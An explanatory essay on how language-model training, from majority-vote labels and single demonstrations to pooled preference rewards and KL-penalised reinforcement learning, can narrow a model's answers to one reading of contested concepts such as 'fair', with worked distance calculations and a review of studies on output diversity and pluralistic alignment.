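# Training language models to keep several legitimate readings of a concept

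## What it means to keep or lose the readings of a concept

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models many questions that depend on words reasonable people understand differently, such as whether a film is "appropriate" for a child, whether a post is "harmful", or which applicant is the most "qualified". In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts" screened its whole catalogue with the chatbot ChatGPT instead of having people review each book. Applying a phrase like "sex acts" requires settling what it covers. When a model applies the phrase, its training has often already settled this without anyone choosing the meaning.

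A reading is one defensible way of understanding a concept or a request, and different readings can lead to different answers. For example, an employer ranks all applicants by the same written test and asks a model whether this rule is fair. On reading A, fairness means the same rule for all, so the rule is fair. On reading B, it means equal results across groups, so the rule is unfair if one group passes far more often than another. On reading C, it means repairing past disadvantage, so the rule falls short because the test takes no account of unequal schooling. Suppose 60% of a population hold A, 30% hold B and 10% hold C. These figures are invented, and real people often hold mixtures.

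Readings B and C can lead to the same verdict on this rule. A survey that recorded only "fair" and "unfair" would then show 60 to 40, and a model could match that split without ever giving reading C. So it matters whether a method keeps verdicts or the readings behind them.

### Ambiguous, vague and contested words

A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, and vague when a meaning has unclear boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses "child" to show both. The word is ambiguous because it can mean anyone's offspring or only immature offspring. The second meaning is also vague, because no amount of inquiry will find the day on which a person stops being immature. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but cannot remove the vagueness the same way, because intending "child" to mean "anyone under eighteen" does not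 make that its literal meaning.

Evaluative words are usually both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even when it refers only to emotional harm, some cases are borderline. Reading B of "fair" is also vague, because the idea of equal results doesn't specify how far apart two groups' pass rates can be and still count as equal.

Some disputes about a concept continue even after every clarification. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts whose proper use involves endless disputes about their proper use. Gallie held that such disputes can be genuine, with respectable arguments on each side. His model case is an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points or referees, in which "the champions" are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height or spin. Each team's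 supporters call it the champions, and no general principle decides between them, because a good throw needs some of every quality and the supporters weigh the qualities differently.

Gallie first gave five conditions for such a concept. People use it to praise an achievement, the achievement is complex, and people can rank its parts in different orders of importance. The concept can also change unpredictably with circumstances, and each party knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their criteria. Gallie saw that these conditions would also admit a merely confused word, which covers two separate ideas nobody needs to dispute, so he added two more. All parties must trace their use to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves the original achievement. His real examples included democracy and social justice.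 He gave social justice just two readings: reward according to merit, and a distribution that assures a worthwhile life to everyone who co-operates.

"Fair" in hiring easily meets the first five conditions. The last is harder to establish, and Gallie left it open even for democracy, where rivalry over the word might only increase conflict. The analysis still matters for training, because a model can resolve ordinary ambiguity by asking the user which sense they mean, but this helps much less with a contested concept. An employer who asks whether a rule is fair may want help choosing between the senses.

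### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, introduced the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model silently settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. This bypasses the practices through which people negotiate and justify meanings. "Ambiguity" here includes vagueness but excludes words with several dictionary senses of which only one fits the context.

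Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT this question to test the word's ordinary meaning. The model answered with an unqualified yes, but said no when the prompt was worded differently, and gave a tidy explanation each time. Critics of using models this way mostly object that the model is unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that there was one correct answer for a reliable model to find.

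People and courts fix the meanings of words all the time, but the paper gives three reasons to treat models separately. First, a model is cheap and always available, so a single tendency reaches a very large number of users. Second, people may be more inclined to take a model's polished answer as final, where they would treat a colleague's answer as material for their own thinking, though the paper qualifies this with "perhaps". Third, institutions resolve meanings through recognisable procedures, with named authors whose decisions others can appeal. The third reason seems the firmest, since it depends on how institutions work and not on a guess about users' psychology. The first depends on models being consistent, which the trampoline case shows they are not always.

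The authors write that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. They consider collapse a concern only when it leads to one of the harms they list, such as hiding reasonable alternatives from the user or presenting a value judgment as a neutral finding. Counting single-reading answers therefore doesn't measure harm. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that a court must issue one binding ruling but can formally record the dissenting opinions beside it. Similarly, a model that has to give the employer a yes or no could add a sentence noting the other readings.

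Developers can influence which readings a model keeps mostly through post-training. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, in which "fair" appears in all its readings. Post-training is everything after that. The developer usually starts by fine-tuning the model to imitate good answers in example conversations. Then people, or other models, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Many developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the chat model as it was before this step. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that developers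 should attend to human values at every stage and not leave them to a hurried post-training. Still, evidence is easiest to get from post-training because, as Xu and colleagues note, its data records individual people's judgments, whereas developers gather pre-training text passively.

For this stage, Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a paragraph of proposals and no experiments. They would train models to recognise when a query has several readings, and then to present them or ask which one the user means. Developers could add collections of ambiguous questions, such as AmbigQA and CLAMBER, to the fine-tuning and preference data, so that listing the options counts as good behaviour. They could also adjust rewards so that hedging or abstaining sometimes earns a higher reward than a decisive answer. The proposals are sensible, but AmbigQA consists of factual questions whose answers depend on what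 the asker meant. Learning to notice that two films share a title does not by itself teach a model to notice that "fair" has rival readings.

### Disagreement that is not about readings

A developer who wants to keep several readings of a concept will look for them in human disagreement, since different readings lead people to disagree, but much disagreement has other causes. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank gave the name "human label variation" to plausible differences between the labels that people assign to the same item, and distinguished them from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. "Variation" suits many labelling tasks, but it fits Gallie's disputants less well, since each of them thinks the others are wrong.

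Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, devised a test for labelling errors. Four raters judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs made the second true, made it false or left it open, and wrote an explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the rater who chose it now rejected every explanation given for it. By this test, 37.6% of the items contained an error, but an average of 1.5 labels per item survived, so the data contained both real variation and mistakes. The error share is not a general rate, because the items came from a set chosen for earlier disagreement.

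In one item, the first sentence said the price of newspaper inserts "might be as low as" 5 or 6 cents, and the second put the cost at as much as $5. A rater called this a contradiction but later withdrew the label, though two colleagues still found the rater's explanation sensible. The test would have more difficulty with a contested concept. If someone moved from reading A to reading B after seeing a colleague's argument, the test would record that change of mind as a mistake.

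Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that separates the sources of a label: how a particular rater interprets the item, how hard the item is for everybody, the rater's stable habits, and momentary lapses. In an invented example, two raters judge twice whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no both times, which suggests that they apply different standards. Both raters change their answers the second time they judge "Oh, that's just perfect", which suggests that the item is unclear.

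Their results depend heavily on how error is defined. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error as other items when error meant departing from the consensus label, but only about 0.68 times the odds when it meant departing from the rater's own later judgment. The first figure partly reflects the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items. Even so, the contrast suggests that cleaning data by deleting minority labels may remove judgments the raters would stand by. The study had only four raters and used an inference task, so its results can't be used to estimate what share of disagreement over "fair" or "harmful" is interpretive.

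Being uncertain about a fact differs from recognizing several legitimate readings of a concept. More hiring data would show whether the written test lowers the share of women the employer hires, but not whether a lower share makes the test unfair. If a model outputs "60%", it could mean either that the model gives a 60% chance that the test lowers the share or that 60% of people hold reading A. Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies, so it has no meaning until we specify what those frequencies measure.

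Varied wording can also be mistaken for varied readings. Ten differently worded answers contain only one reading if they all take fairness to mean one rule for everyone. Wu and Bodhwani (2026, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*) make the general point that neither the number of views a model generates nor the diversity of its vocabulary shows that it represents people's positions. The confusion also arises with human data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Diverging Preferences*) examined disagreements between raters about which of two chatbot answers was better. In two datasets, the answers reflected distinct valid interpretations of the request in only 20% and 22% of the sampled disagreements. Length played a part in 38% and 44%, and a disagreement could have several causes. A method that preserves all of this disagreement will therefore preserve many differences in formatting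 preferences along with the different readings.

### Three aims for a model

A developer who has found genuine readings still has to decide what the model should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three aims that most later work has adopted.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a named population does. If 60% of that population held reading A of the hiring rule, 30% held B and 10% held C, the model would answer from each reading in those proportions when asked many times. This is useful for simulating surveys. But the model would give common opinions more often even when they are harmful, and someone has to choose the population.

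Under Overton pluralism, a single response should present all the reasonable answers, here A, B and C. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority agrees with it. The model gives false balance to views with little support if the window is too wide, and omits reading C, with its 10%, if the window is too narrow.

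A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully follows a reading or perspective it is given. An employer who says "judge this by equal results across groups" should get an answer that applies B throughout, without reverting to A. The developer must still decide which perspectives to allow, and a broadly defined one ("answer as a woman would") makes stereotyped answers more likely.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that these aims can conflict. A model with perfect distributional pluralism gives each employer one answer, so six in ten hear only reading A, with no sign that another exists. This is still ambiguity collapse by Gur-Arieh and colleagues' definition, and it happens in every conversation, though the reading given varies. An Overton response avoids the collapse but doesn't show how many people hold each view unless the model adds the shares. When someone asks for advice about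 a contested concept, the Overton and steerable aims are usually the relevant ones. The distributional aim is the easiest to measure, which helps explain why so much of the evidence concerns it.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

If a trained model answers from readings A, B and C in 90%, 8% and 2% of cases, two standard measures can quantify how far this distribution is from the population's 60%, 30% and 10%.

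Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the shares and halves the sum:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.90| + |0.30 − 0.08| + |0.10 − 0.02|) = ½ × (0.30 + 0.22 + 0.08) = 0.30

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. A distance of 0.30 means that 30% of the model's answers would have to move to another reading for the two distributions to match again.

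KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) works with ratios. For each reading, one takes the natural logarithm of the population's share divided by the model's share, weights it by the population's share, and adds up the results:

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.08) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.02) ≈ −0.24 + 0.40 + 0.16 ≈ 0.31

This divergence, from population to model, is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. The divergence from model to population is about 0.23 nats, so a reported KL figure is incomplete without its direction. The table shows some other possible models.

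| Model's answers (A / B / C) | Total variation | KL, population to model | KL, model to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.26 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.51 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (equal thirds) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The second and third models have the same total variation distance, although one still gives reading C occasionally and the other never does. KL divergence from population to model is infinite for the model that never gives C, because the population sometimes gives that reading and the model assigns it no probability. KL divergence from model to population barely differs between the two models. The population-to-model direction, or a separate check on each reading, is therefore better for detecting the loss of minority readings.

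The last row shows that a smaller distance does not always mean a model better reflects what people think. A model that picks a reading at random reflects nothing about their views, yet it is closer to the population than the 90/8/2 model on total variation and on KL from population to model. Averages can also hide errors about groups. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two rates. Its distance from the whole population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. They add that a concentrated distribution may be entirely right where people strongly agree. If 90% of the population had held reading A, a model answering 90/8/2 would have lost very little.

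## Where ordinary training narrows the readings

A model could start post-training with answers to the hiring question that match the population's 60/30/10 split and end up giving reading A almost every time, even though nobody decided that A was right. Each standard step can contribute to this narrowing, and the effects can build up because each step starts from the model the previous one produced.

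### Majority labels

Some training data consists of labels from raters, who mark a post as harmful or harmless, or a rule as fair or unfair. The developer trains a model to predict these labels. When raters disagree, developers often keep only the majority answer. If 100 people from the example population judged the written test, 60 would call it fair and 40 unfair, so the label would be "fair". The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. It reaches zero only if the model answers "fair" every time.

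The vote discards 40 judgments. Keeping them would restore the 60/40 split but would not separate B from C, because a form that records only a verdict has already merged them.

Keeping one randomly chosen rater's label per item preserves more of the disagreement than majority voting does. Across many similar questions, about 40% of the labels would be "unfair", and a model that treated the questions alike would learn roughly that rate. Majority voting would give every question the same label.

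Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe models that confidently label text as offensive or inoffensive when human raters sharply disagree, and that sort gender-neutral names into "male" and "female". They call this a "loss of residuals" because borderline cases get a clean label and users can't see that they were borderline. The examples fit the account above but don't isolate majority labels as the cause. They also note that users and deployment settings often require a single label.

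### Demonstrations with one answer

Fine-tuning applies the same loss to whole answers. Each prompt typically comes with one demonstration, written by a person or another model. If the demonstrations about fairness split 60/30/10 among three readings across the dataset, the loss is lowest when the model's answers split that way too. If one teacher model wrote them all and always took reading A, the loss is lowest when the model always takes reading A.

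Fine-tuning therefore moves a model towards the level of variety in its data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found no built-in tendency towards narrower answers. Some models gave more varied answers than the target data, and fine-tuning could bring a model closer to the target whether its answers were too varied or not varied enough. A developer who wants to keep readings B and C needs demonstrations that contain them.

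The clearest stage-by-stage evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Researchers can therefore compare a base model, which has only been pre-trained, with its own post-trained versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for 13 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. To measure diversity, they used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between the lists.

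Two of the family's lines went through the same three training stages with different data. In the first stage, the "Think" line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, and the "Instruct" line from about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

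| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Remaining at the end | 38% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep first drop in the Think line to its having only two teachers. That is plausible, but the two lines aren't independent. Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its −38% is a partial recovery from the Think model's −62%. Both lines ended with about a third of the original diversity. The choice of data seems to have affected when diversity was lost more than how much was lost.

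The Think line lost 78% on PRISM, one of two datasets chosen to test whether training imposes a single perspective on contested topics. But a second program, which checks whether one text contradicts another, still found many contradictions among the Think answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence, and they note that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost.

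Varied wording was an even less reliable sign of varied meaning. In story writing, the Think model's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming problems, while 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. Nobody can do the same for "fair", because there is no answer key to show which lost answers were mistakes and which were legitimate readings.

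### Pooled preferences

Next, the developer usually pools all the raters' comparisons of answers and fits one reward model to them. An answer based on reading A can then score higher simply because more raters hold A.

Raters may also favour familiar text when they see no difference in substance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias" and connect it with findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and trust what is easy to process. To test for it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured each answer's typicality by the probability a base model gave its text.

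More typical answers received higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. The effect is statistically very clear, but it may not all be bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. Raters would probably favour a familiar phrasing of "the same rule for everyone", but the test compared individual texts and did not measure whether raters favour familiar readings.

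### Reward maximisation

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that does best on

average reward − β × KL divergence from the new model to the reference model

The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its starting point. This objective has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from the new model to this solution. The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so this solution maximizes the objective. DPO uses a different method to target the same solution.

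Suppose each reading corresponds to a single answer, and the reference model gives answers A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If all three earn the same reward, exp(reward/β) multiplies each probability by the same factor. Dividing by Z cancels that factor, so the trained model keeps the same proportions.

Now let A earn 1.0 and the others 0.9, with β at 0.05. The gap of 0.1 is two times β, so A gains a factor of e², about 7.39, relative to B and C:

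- A: 0.60 × 7.39 ≈ 4.43
- B: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30
- C: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

Dividing each by the total of 4.83 gives about 92/6/2. A difference in reward that would be hard to notice when reading two answers has cut C from one answer in ten to one in fifty. The outcome depends on the size of the gap relative to β:

| β | Factor in favour of A | A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 65 / 26 / 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 80 / 15 / 5 |
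| 0.05 | 7.39 | 92 / 6 / 2 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | over 99.99 / under 0.01 / under 0.01 |

The formula does not inherently favour majorities. With β at 0.05, B would match A if its reward were about 0.035 higher. But pooled preferences and a bias toward familiar text both tend to shift the reward gap in A's favour.

The penalty also preserves the reference model's proportions, not the population's. If fine-tuning has already moved the model to 90/8/2, equal rewards will keep it there, and the same gap of 0.1 will move it to about 98.5/1.2/0.3. The penalty does little to protect a rare reading, because it uses KL divergence from model to reference, which rises very little when such a reading is lost. With a 60/30/10 reference and β at 0.05, moving from 90/8/2 to 90/10/0 adds only about 0.001 to the penalty. The exact solution never takes C to zero, but an employer who asks once will almost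 certainly not see it.

*Verbalized Sampling* adds the raters' bias to this formula. If the reward is an answer's true merit plus α times the logarithm of its reference probability, the solution raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β before weighting by merit. Equally good answers then no longer keep their reference proportions. When α equals β, the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 78%, 20% and 2% after normalizing.

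The measured α of 0.57 can't legitimately be put into the formula. The researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) and from HelpSteer's rating scale, while the formula requires the probability of the whole answer and the reward model's own scale. Using 0.57 anyway, with β at 0.05, would give a power of more than 12 and leave practically nothing but A. The researchers' test supports the direction of the effect but not its size in a real training run.

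Treating each reading as a single answer also ignores that a reading can be worded in several ways. Training can favor the most typical wording even when it doesn't belong to the most common reading. Suppose the reference model expresses A in six ways, each with a probability of 10%, but B in only one way, with a probability of 30%, and C in only one way, with a probability of 10%. Squaring these probabilities gives A a total of 0.06, B 0.09 and C 0.01, or about 38%, 56% and 6% after normalization. B overtakes A because all of B's probability is on one wording.

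The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which real runs may not reach. The reinforcement learning stage in Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, which in theory should concentrate all the probability on the top-scoring answers, yet the Think line regained a little diversity. Six further Olmo models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. All these runs used rewards from tasks with checkable results, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning on people's preferences about fairness. Developers can change the training objective so that the model keeps several good answers.

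### What finished models give

Some of the evidence for narrowing comes from comparing finished models. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had gone through preference training, and every model simulated a population of people. In one task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, then did so again. In a population with real differences, one person's two answers resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. The human score for this pattern was 15.82, and no model reached it. Preference-trained models scored lower than the others, with a regression coefficient of −0.495.

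In the other task, people and models judged which of two animals, or two American politicians, was more similar to a third. The researchers then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, about whom views would be expected to differ more. The models' probabilities were mostly lower than these, and the models did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. In preference-trained models, the probability was a further 0.079 lower.

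These results compare fine-tuned models with models trained on AI-generated preferences, not base models with their own post-trained versions. The only base model in the set, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers excluded it, which also removed the only comparison involving preferences collected from people. The two models in each remaining pair share a base model, but the preference-trained one is not always a further-trained version of the fine-tuned one, so other differences in their training may contribute to the gap. The results still suggest that preference training narrows answers further than fine-tuning does, which fits the later drop at the DPO stage in Olmo's Instruct line, but they don't measure how much fine-tuning had already narrowed them.

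In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) looked at contested terms more directly. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including "democracy", "free speech" and "affirmative action", using 200 prompts for each. They broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their score is the number of equally common claims that would produce the same spread. The example population's 60/30/10 split of readings would score about 2.5, and a model's 90/8/2 split about 1.5.

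Grouping by meaning avoids a weakness of distance-based measures, which can rate opposite statements as similar. A standard program for comparing sentences gave a similarity of 0.94 to the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not. Such a measure could fail to distinguish opposite verdicts on the hiring rule.

Every model in the study made less varied claims than the top results of a Google search. Of the models, GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search. Scores had risen over successive releases in every model family but one. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

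Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models give a few generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech" while rarer reasonable interpretations effectively disappear. The published counts support the first part better than the second. For "democracy", the most common claims were general, and the fifth most common appeared about half as often as the first. The same was true of the Berlin Wall and K-pop, so this concentration isn't limited to contested concepts. The counts also measure claims rather than readings, and a hundred different facts about elections can all assume that democracy means majority rule.

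Wright and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results cannot show which stage of training caused the gap. They found that larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, which they suggest is because larger models memorise more of their training text. If so, part of the narrowing would begin before post-training.

### Whether the narrowing begins in pre-training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences the base model already has. They first sampled answers from four models in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families after each stage of post-training, taking 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. Answers were already very similar after fine-tuning, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly. This comparison left out the base models, so it couldn't show how much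 of the similarity came from fine-tuning and how much the base models already had.

Researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. When asked for metaphors about those topics, the model showed a favourite for four of the five. The fine-tuning data, which had taught the model the format, could not have been the source of these favourites.

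Adding one metaphor per topic to the training data raised that metaphor's share of answers to between 48% and 92% if it was already the model's most common one. If it was the sixth most common, its share reached only 1 to 12%. A single example was not enough for the model to adopt deliberately odd food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich.

Prompts alone could bring out the same behaviour in untouched base models. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's completions compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of the completions called time a river. Two other base models called time a thief in 85% and 76% of their completions.

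Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results don't quite support this, because the model learned the odd metaphor for time after training on five to seven copies of it. The image that dominated in the base model also did not always dominate after post-training, and example metaphors drawn from nature shifted the answers towards nature. A base model seems to have several images that could dominate, and the context or the training data helps to select one. The study covers five metaphor topics and no contested concepts, and the researchers did not analyse any pre-training text.

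The Olmo 3 results fit an explanation in which pre-training largely influences which reading comes out ahead, and post-training largely influences how far ahead it gets. Post-training made the answers much less varied than the base model's, but two different datasets led to a similar final level of variety, as one would expect if both drew out tendencies already in the base model. The formula for reward maximisation also fits this explanation, because it multiplies the reference probabilities rather than replacing them.

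If readings behave like metaphors, a single demonstration of reading C would have little effect on a model that rarely gives C, and a developer would need to include several. The other readings may also still be recoverable after training. *Verbalized Sampling* asked post-trained models for several answers with a probability for each, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which recovered almost no diversity. Asking for several answers works better, at least for stories and jokes. But an employer who doesn't know that "fair" has other readings has no reason to ask for them.

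## Deciding which readings count and collecting the data

A developer who wants a model to offer readings B and C unprompted needs training data that contain them. To collect these data, the developer has to decide whose readings to look for, who judges whether a reading is legitimate, what answers raters may give, and how many raters see each item. Any of these decisions can keep a reading out of the training data.

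### Whose readings

The 60/30/10 split describes one invented population. Suppose half of it is women, who split 40/45/15, and half is men, who split 80/15/5. If three-quarters of a developer's raters were men, the measured split would be 70/22.5/7.5. Both of the less common readings would look rarer than they are, even if every rater answered sincerely.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim about pluralism should name the people it refers to: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Smaller groups contain fewer respondents, so estimates for them are less certain. Every study on Overton pluralism included in their review used a whole population, so none tested whether a model covers the views within a particular country or subgroup.

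Many datasets don't allow such a test. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a study of who rates AI answers as safe, found only eight datasets that report both demographic and geographic information about raters.

Demographic groups are a poor substitute for readings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement within each sex was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women will probably get a wider range of judgments, but still has to find out what each rater means by "toxic".

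### Four sources of readings

The most direct source of readings is disagreement between raters. It shows how people apply a word to actual cases, and it can reveal a reading that the developer had not thought of. But a verdict alone doesn't show which reading a rater used, and some disagreement has other causes, so it helps to have raters write down their reasons. If one rater writes "everyone took the same test" and another writes "poorer schools don't prepare people for it", the developer can tell reading A from reading C.

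Representative surveys can estimate how many people in a named population hold a view, which a pool of hired raters usually can't do. But respondents can choose only from the options the survey's designers wrote. If the choice is between a hiring rule that treats everyone alike and one that produces equal results, the survey can't record reading C, however many respondents hold it. Survey questions are also about general attitudes, so somebody has to work out what those attitudes imply for a particular hiring rule.

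Experts can list readings that few people in a sample would put into words. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used this approach for medical cases. For each case, the researchers identified which values in medical ethics favoured each of two possible recommendations, then checked whether a model's answer discussed values on both sides. Models did well, with an average coverage of 0.86, but the score doesn't penalise a model for missing a consideration that the list also omits. An expert list also doesn't show what share of people hold each reading, so it can't support distributional pluralism without a survey.

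Synthetic data, written by a language model, are the cheapest source and can supply thousands of examples of a rare reading. But a model that has already narrowed towards reading A may write weak or stereotyped versions of reading C, and training on these could reinforce the narrowing. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating an invented persona as equivalent to a measured population. One remedy is to start from real answers. To build the dataset *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn individual people's survey responses into example conversations. Training on the survey-based data brought a model 18.1% closer to a profile of Indian values, compared with 7.0% for the same number of examples based on invented personas.

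These sources work best together. Experts and open discussion are good for finding readings, and surveys are good for measuring how many people hold each one. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts single opinions from natural crowd discussions and groups similar ones. A developer could build a list of readings of "fair" the same way, then ask a representative sample of people which ones they hold.

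### Popularity and legitimacy

A reading's legitimacy depends on the reasons for it, not on how many people hold it. If most employers in a town took "qualified" to include being a man, that reading would still not be defensible. Likewise, Reading C is no weaker for having only 10% support.

The PLURAL dataset follows opinion alone. If a survey respondent said that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to jobs than women, the pipeline generated answers defending that position. Agarwal and colleagues did this deliberately, to mirror the survey, and left the handling of controversial values to others. This is a sound way to record opinion, but it would be a mistake to use the same data as a list of what a model should present as reasonable.

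Common definitions of Overton pluralism do not fully separate whether a reading is legitimate from whether it is widely accepted. Sorensen and colleagues treat wide agreement as sufficient for a reading to count, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses social acceptability as a criterion. An Overton window defined that way a century ago would have excluded readings of "equality" that most people now accept.

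Someone therefore has to judge separately whether a reading is legitimate. Experts can check whether it is coherent and whether its supporters have answers to the standard objections, but they may share their profession's blind spots. The people who hold the reading know best whether a description of it is accurate, but they are not impartial about its merits.

Raters can contribute if the developer asks them whether they hold a reading themselves and whether a reasonable person could hold it for the reason given. Gallie's disputants would often answer no to the first question and yes to the second about a rival reading, since each side has some grasp of the other's criteria. Answers to the first question show what share of raters hold the reading, and answers to the second are evidence of its legitimacy. The developer shouldn't treat the second question as a simple vote, though, because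 a majority could then rule a minority's reading unreasonable. It is safer for named people to decide which readings count and publish their reasons, so that others can challenge their decisions.

### The false-balance objection

Training a model to present several readings may teach it to treat settled questions as open. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. In its example, a writer accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. The paper also cites research in which a false position swayed an audience even when a fact-check accompanied it, so adding a correction to a model's answer may not undo the effect of including a false reading.

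The main reply is that false balance occurs only when evidence or consensus has settled a question. If hiring records settle how the written test affects the share of women hired, a model should report the finding and not invent another side. What fairness requires is still an open question. Training data should include both kinds of question so that the model learns when to give one answer and when to give several.

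A model can also present a reading without giving it equal weight. It can report that most people in a named population hold A and few hold C, if the developer has measured this. The shares need careful wording, because a reader may take "10%" to mean that C is probably wrong. Leaving out B and C also favors one reading, because it gives A all the weight.

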